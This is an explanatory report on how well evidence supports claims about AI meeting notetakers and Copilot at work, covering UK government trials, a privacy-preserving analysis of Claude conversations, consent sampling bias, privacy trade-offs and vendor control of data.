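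British probation staff used a notetaker called Justice Transcribe to summarise more than 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and July 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). No laboratory study could show use on this scale, but the total doesn't show whether the same people kept using the tool. To show that, the ministry would have to publish how many of the people who used it in the first month still did so in the ninth.

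The ministry also estimates a saving of 200,000 hours. It assumed, without measuring, that each of the 1.2 million summaries saves about ten minutes, and it labels the result an "illustrative estimate only".

The count of meetings may be accurate, but the total also depends on the figure of ten minutes saved per meeting. Computer Weekly's *Labour puts Humphrey AI to work for council admin* reports that early government tests of Minute, another notetaker, put the saving at an hour of administration for every one-hour meeting. At that rate, the total for the probation meetings would be 1.2 million hours instead of 200,000.

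### What British civil servants reported about Copilot

At the end of 2024, 20,000 British government employees in 12 organisations tried Microsoft's Copilot for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) found that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from a survey in which people chose a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the analysts used the midpoint of each range.

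In this trial, 20,000 government workers received licences and 7,115 answered the survey, of whom 17% noticed no clear saving. Microsoft's claim that 20,000 government workers reported saving time comes from this trial and overstates its results. If the people who didn't answer saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but the calculation still relies on respondents' own estimates, and the freelancers in Microsoft's laboratory experiment guessed three times the saving that researchers measured.

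One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, checked some of its staff's estimates. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) analysed diaries from 300 licence holders, who recorded each task they used Copilot for during one week, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Evaluators then watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, and a colleague marked the results without knowing who had used the tool.

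| Task | Average saving in diaries | Average saving when observed | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 13 seconds | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making presentations | None | 8 minutes | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data | 36 minutes | 4 minutes lost | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The observed tasks were short, so the minutes are not directly comparable. With so few people, one slow worker could also change an average. For data analysis, the diaries showed a time saving, but the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate. Measuring only time would be misleading for the presentations, because Copilot users finished sooner but made much worse slides.

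Staff used Copilot most often to transcribe or summarise meetings, which accounted for 234 of the 1,424 uses in the diaries. The evaluators chose to observe the tasks with the largest reported gains and losses, which did not include this one, so the only evidence on meetings is what people wrote in their diaries.

Those entries originally implied a saving of 1.2 hours per meeting. The evaluators reduced this to 0.7 hours by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use Copilot's output or wouldn't have done the task without Copilot. For example, someone who spends 15 minutes on a summary she would never have written by hand counts as losing 15 minutes. This correction addresses a real problem, since people without an AI tool often write no minutes. But it treats every extra summary as worthless, although some presumably helped a colleague who had missed the meeting.

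The department's usage records provide another check on the 26-minute daily saving. Licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes to reach that total. This is possible for a meeting summary but unlikely for an email. Survey respondents may have used Copilot more than the average licence holder, but the department could not check this because Microsoft's dashboard did not provide data on individuals.

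### A comparison group that did not settle the matter

Neither of these evaluations could compare Copilot users with a large group of colleagues who did not have it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) made this comparison by surveying 1,716 people with Copilot and 2,535 without it about the time they spent on eight routine tasks. Its main result is a saving of 19 minutes a day.

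However, the figure is probably not a daily total. The report also estimates the saving for each of eight tasks, from nine minutes a day for summarising meetings to 26 for finding information. These estimates average 19 minutes and add up to 155. A saving of more than two and a half hours a day is hard to believe, and only 30% of the Copilot users thought they were saving more than an hour. More likely, the two groups differed in other ways or answered the questions differently.

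The department gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so the users were probably keener on AI than the comparison group. To correct for this, analysts adjusted for seniority, age, type of job and other background characteristics, which left the estimate at 11 minutes. Also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19. Since one adjustment changed the estimate so much, adjusting for something the department didn't measure, such as how busy people were, could change it again. The department also measured interest in AI near the end of the trial, when months of using Copilot may already have affected it.

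The Australian government's Copilot trial had a similar weakness because its participants nominated themselves, as the Digital Transformation Agency acknowledges. Allocating the licences by lottery would have addressed this better than any statistical adjustment, and the six-month Copilot experiment had shown that employers will accept a lottery.

Small errors in estimated time savings matter when an employer buys a tool for all its staff. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, reports that the health service chose the rollout after a 30,000-person trial reported an average saving of 43 minutes per person a day. Across 505,000 users, an error of one minute in that average amounts to about 8,400 hours a day.

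### Linking people's ratings to call data

Surveys are more useful when researchers can connect each answer to a particular meeting. In *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness*, Hosseinkashi, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) did this with about 15,000 ratings that people at five large organisations gave at the end of video meetings in 2022. The calling software recorded features such as the number of attendees and whether each person spoke, so the researchers did not have to rely on anyone's memory for these details. The study predates the wide use of generative AI in meetings, but its method would suit today's tools.

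Whether attendees spoke was the strongest predictor of how inclusive they found a meeting and, through that, of how effective they found it. Ratings fell by one percentage point for every two extra people in the meeting. Among people with their video off, those wearing a headset had 20% higher odds of speaking. If half of those without a headset spoke, about 55% of those with one would have spoken.

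These are correlations, so a company can't assume that handing out headsets would make people speak. Someone may put on a headset because they expect to speak. People may also speak more in meetings that concern them and rate those meetings more highly. If so, a tool that prompts silent attendees could raise participation without improving the meeting for them.

Hosseinkashi and colleagues also found that people avoid giving poor ratings, which leaves little room for a good tool to raise the average. Changing the survey's design could reduce this tendency. Replacing the survey with a prediction from call data worked less well. The general patterns held across the five organisations, but a model trained to predict individual ratings at one could be much less accurate at another. A company that buys software to score its meetings would therefore need to check the scores against its own employees'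 ratings.

### Analysing 250,000 conversations without reading them

Call data show who spoke but not what they said. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a method that keeps some information about content. They studied 249,834 conversations between people and Anthropic's chatbot Claude on its website in April and May 2026. The researchers, who work at Stanford University, never saw the conversations.

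Shao and colleagues wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis with a system called Clio. An AI model read each conversation and labelled it, for example by how much harm a mistake could do or whether the user or the AI led the work. Clio then grouped similar conversations and described each group. Shao and colleagues received the descriptions, along with each group's size and distribution of labels. They could see that many people had trouble with the AI while debugging software, but not what any one person had typed.

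About a third of the conversations involved no task with clear stakes. Of the rest, 56% (about 37% of all conversations) concerned work where mistakes would affect outsiders, be hard to undo or have a large impact. Users led the work in 72% of conversations. They gave up more control over routine documents, and the AI did most or all of the work in 59% of conversations about making presentations. Something slowed or obstructed the user in about half of all conversations, and in 79% of those the user tried to fix it.

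The study covers chats between one person and an AI, not meetings. It could show that someone asked Claude to shorten the minutes, but not whether colleagues read or disputed them. It also defines work loosely, including coursework and health questions, and its conversations came from personal accounts, not company accounts. Shao and colleagues note that their data come from one provider and omit Anthropic's agent products, which account for a large and growing share of work with AI.

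The researchers also could not check the labels against the conversations, which is a more basic limitation. Instead, they tested each labelling instruction on ten conversations from a public collection. The AI model's labels matched the human labels only 56% of the time at first, so the researchers revised the instructions until they matched every time. This is weak evidence of accuracy because they used the same ten conversations for revision and testing. Even ten correct labels out of ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%.

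Labelling errors do most damage to estimates of rare things. The model classified 7.8% of all conversations as high-stakes, meaning that a mistake could have severe consequences. Suppose it recognises 80% of the truly high-stakes conversations and wrongly applies the label to 5% of the others. If p is the true share, then:

0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.078

This gives a p of about 3.7%, less than half the reported figure. The two error rates are invented, but nobody outside Anthropic can replace them with real ones.

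### More coverage usually means less content

The studies of real work form a rough scale, from full access to a few meetings to almost no information about a huge number.

| Evidence | Coverage | What researchers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings donated for *Are We On Track?* | 12 meetings | Everything people said, plus interviews |
| Shao and colleagues' grouped logs | 249,834 conversations | Labels and descriptions of groups |
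| Hosseinkashi and colleagues' ratings and call data | About 15,000 ratings | Ratings, attendance, who spoke |
| Copilot field experiment | 7,137 workers | Time in meetings, email and documents |
| Justice Transcribe | 1.2 million meetings | That someone requested a summary |

A company could apply the grouped approach to its own meetings. A model could read the transcripts and report only that, say, 30% of project meetings ended without anyone being assigned a task, compared with 22% in teams with a notetaker. This would fill part of the gap left by the Copilot experiment. But it would still require a transcript of each meeting, so everyone there would have to cooperate.

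### When everyone has to agree

A chatbot user can decide alone to share a conversation, but a recorded meeting contains other people's words too. If each of n people independently agrees with probability p, the chance that all agree is pⁿ. If p is 0.9, that chance is 81% for two people, 43% for eight and 12% for twenty.

The resulting sample can look very different from the company's calendar. Suppose a company holds 100 meetings:

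| People in the meeting | Meetings held | Chance that all agree | Expected recordings | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 81% | 40.5 | 69% |
| 8 | 40 | 43% | 17.2 | 29% |
| 20 | 10 | 12% | 1.2 | 2% |

Large meetings make up 10% of the meetings on the calendar but only 2% of those in the sample. Researchers who know how many meetings of each size took place can correct for this by giving the large ones more weight, but a single recording would then have to represent all ten large meetings.

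Refusals that depend on what people expect to discuss are harder to correct for. Suppose a fifth of the eight-person meetings are tense, and each person agrees to record those with a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9. The chance that all eight agree falls from 43% to about 6%, so tense meetings make up about 3% of the eight-person recordings instead of 20%. The recordings would make the company look more harmonious than it is and would contain few arguments on which to test a tool.

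People don't decide independently whether to consent. If everybody follows the manager's lead and the manager agrees 90% of the time, 90% of meetings enter the sample whatever their size. Large meetings would then no longer be underrepresented, but individual consent would be meaningless. Researchers could instead ask each person privately and delete the speech of anyone who refuses. This keeps more meetings in the sample, but a discussion with one person's speech missing may be impossible to follow, and the others' replies can reveal what that person said.

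### Law, confidentiality and gatekeepers

In the United States, federal law generally allows one participant to record a call without telling the others, but California and several other states require everyone's consent. In the European Union, an organisation needs a legal basis to process a recording of identifiable people. Consent can be that basis only if people give it freely, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Researchers may therefore need to rely on a different legal basis and, for ethical reasons, still give employees a real chance to refuse.

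In Germany, employees elect works councils to represent them within a company, and these councils have a right to negotiate over technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. A tool that logs how long each person speaks could easily fall under this rule. Negotiations may delay a study by months, but they can also produce protections, such as a ban on using the data in appraisals, that make people more willing to take part.

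A company may refuse to let researchers study its meetings even if every employee consents. The meetings cover prices, legal advice and plans for redundancies, and some of this information belongs to clients. The company's lawyers have good reason to exclude such confidential meetings, which are also the ones where a summariser's mistake would do the most harm.

The tools' usage records have similar gaps, because people avoid using AI for sensitive matters. Some of the Department for Business and Trade's staff did not know which information Copilot was allowed to handle, and one said they were "more hesitant to use it than I should have been". A record of how often people accepted a tool's summaries would leave out the meetings in which they were too wary to switch it on.

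### How recording changes what people say

Linguists have long worried that recording people changes how they talk. Researchers want to know how people talk when nobody is observing them, but they have to observe people to find out. William Labov called this the observer's paradox. One of his solutions was to ask interviewees about a time they had nearly died, so that they would become absorbed in the story and pay less attention to how they spoke.

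Colleagues absorbed in an urgent problem probably forget about a recorder in much the same way. Their hesitations and interruptions may soon return to normal, which is enough for testing speech recognition. But people who avoid criticising the boss do so deliberately, and more time with the recorder would not remove their reason, which is that somebody could search or forward the transcript.

Recording can also help people contribute. A Department for Business and Trade employee with a hearing disability no longer had to concentrate on every word, because they could use Copilot to check what others had said and then respond. A user at the Department for Work and Pensions said automatic notes "mean you can participate fully in the meeting". Both were describing their own experience with a tool they had chosen to use, but a colleague on the same call might have become more guarded.

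Direct evidence of how recording affects workplace meetings is scarce, partly because researchers have no transcript of an unrecorded meeting to compare with a recorded one. A company could instead choose at random which of its weekly meetings to record, then use call data to compare how long recorded and unrecorded meetings lasted and how many people spoke. If fewer people spoke in recorded meetings, recording would probably be the cause. The comparison would miss changes in what people said, but asking them anonymously afterwards whether they had held anything back could reveal some of those changes.

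How much it matters that people behave differently when recorded depends on the tool and the study. A notetaker has to record or transcribe a meeting to summarise it, so it needs to work in recorded meetings. Altered behaviour is a bigger problem for a study of how people normally make decisions, or for a comparison in which only the group with the tool knows it is being recorded.

### What privacy protections cost

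Removing names, the most familiar protection, limits the harm if a transcript leaks, but a colleague may still recognise the speaker from the project or a favourite phrase. European law still treats the transcript as personal data if someone could identify the people in it. Removing names also rules out tests of how well a notetaker assigns tasks, as it did with the ELITR meetings.

Another option is to keep the recordings inside the company. Outside researchers send in their software, an employee runs it, and only the results leave. This avoids copying the data and leaves the names in the recordings. But if the software counts 400 decisions in a month, the researchers can't look at ten of them to see whether it mistook suggestions for decisions. The company also decides which results to release.

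Sharing only aggregate results, as Anthropic did, protects people further and makes very large samples possible. But researchers have to decide in advance what to ask, and can't follow up on a surprising answer by reading the conversations behind it. Small groups of records are a particular problem. If a wrong summary led to a dispute in three meetings, those meetings might be the most important in the data, but describing them separately could reveal who was there.

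An outside auditor can make up for some of this. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor could read a random sample of conversations or meetings and publish only how often the labels were right. A small sample would be enough. If 170 out of 200 labels were correct, the estimated accuracy would be 85%, plus or minus about five percentage points. For rare labels, the auditor should draw extra cases from those the model flagged and also check some it did not flag. The drawbacks are that a stranger reads private conversations, the audit costs money, and the company could choose an auditor who is unlikely to report poor results.

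### When the seller holds the data

Much of the evidence from real meetings comes from firms that sell meeting software. Microsoft's researchers ran the early Copilot experiments and both large field experiments on meetings, and took part in the study that linked ratings to call data. This is partly because Microsoft owns the records. Academics without an industry partner can recruit a few teams, but they can't examine thousands of calendars.

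Microsoft's researchers published some unfavorable results. They reported that Copilot did not reduce meeting time and that their questions about goals did not clearly improve meetings. The greater danger is what outsiders never see, such as an experiment the company decided not to publish or a product it did not allow anyone to test. Employers can also have an interest in the outcome. The Government Digital Service, for example, ran its trial as part of an initiative to increase the use of AI in the public sector.

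Preregistration can help with some of this. Before collecting data, researchers publish a dated plan stating what they will measure and how they will analyse it. If such a plan had defined email time in the Copilot experiment, readers would know that nobody chose the definition for its result. A public plan also lets people see that a study was planned, even if it is never published. Some journals also agree to publish a study before anyone knows the results.

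In the Department for Work and Pensions' evaluation, analysts chose their eleven main tests and their preferred statistical model before collecting data, and they set a stricter threshold for significance to allow for the number of tests. Their choice of the 19-minute estimate over the 11-minute one was therefore not based on which looked better. But planning the analysis in advance did not make the two groups comparable or people's own estimates accurate.

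Independent replication can reveal errors that the original researchers would repeat. An employer could design its own study instead of leaving that to the seller. It could allocate licences by lottery, time people's work and give the data to a university. To do this well, it would need usage records for individual employees, which the Department for Business and Trade lacked, so it should ask for them in the contract.

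The Claude study is harder to replicate, because only Anthropic can rerun the analysis on the same conversations. But Shao and colleagues published their labelling instructions, so another AI company could apply them to its own logs. If that company found a very different share of high-stakes work, the original figure would probably reflect Claude's users, or the model that labelled the conversations, more than how people use AI in general.
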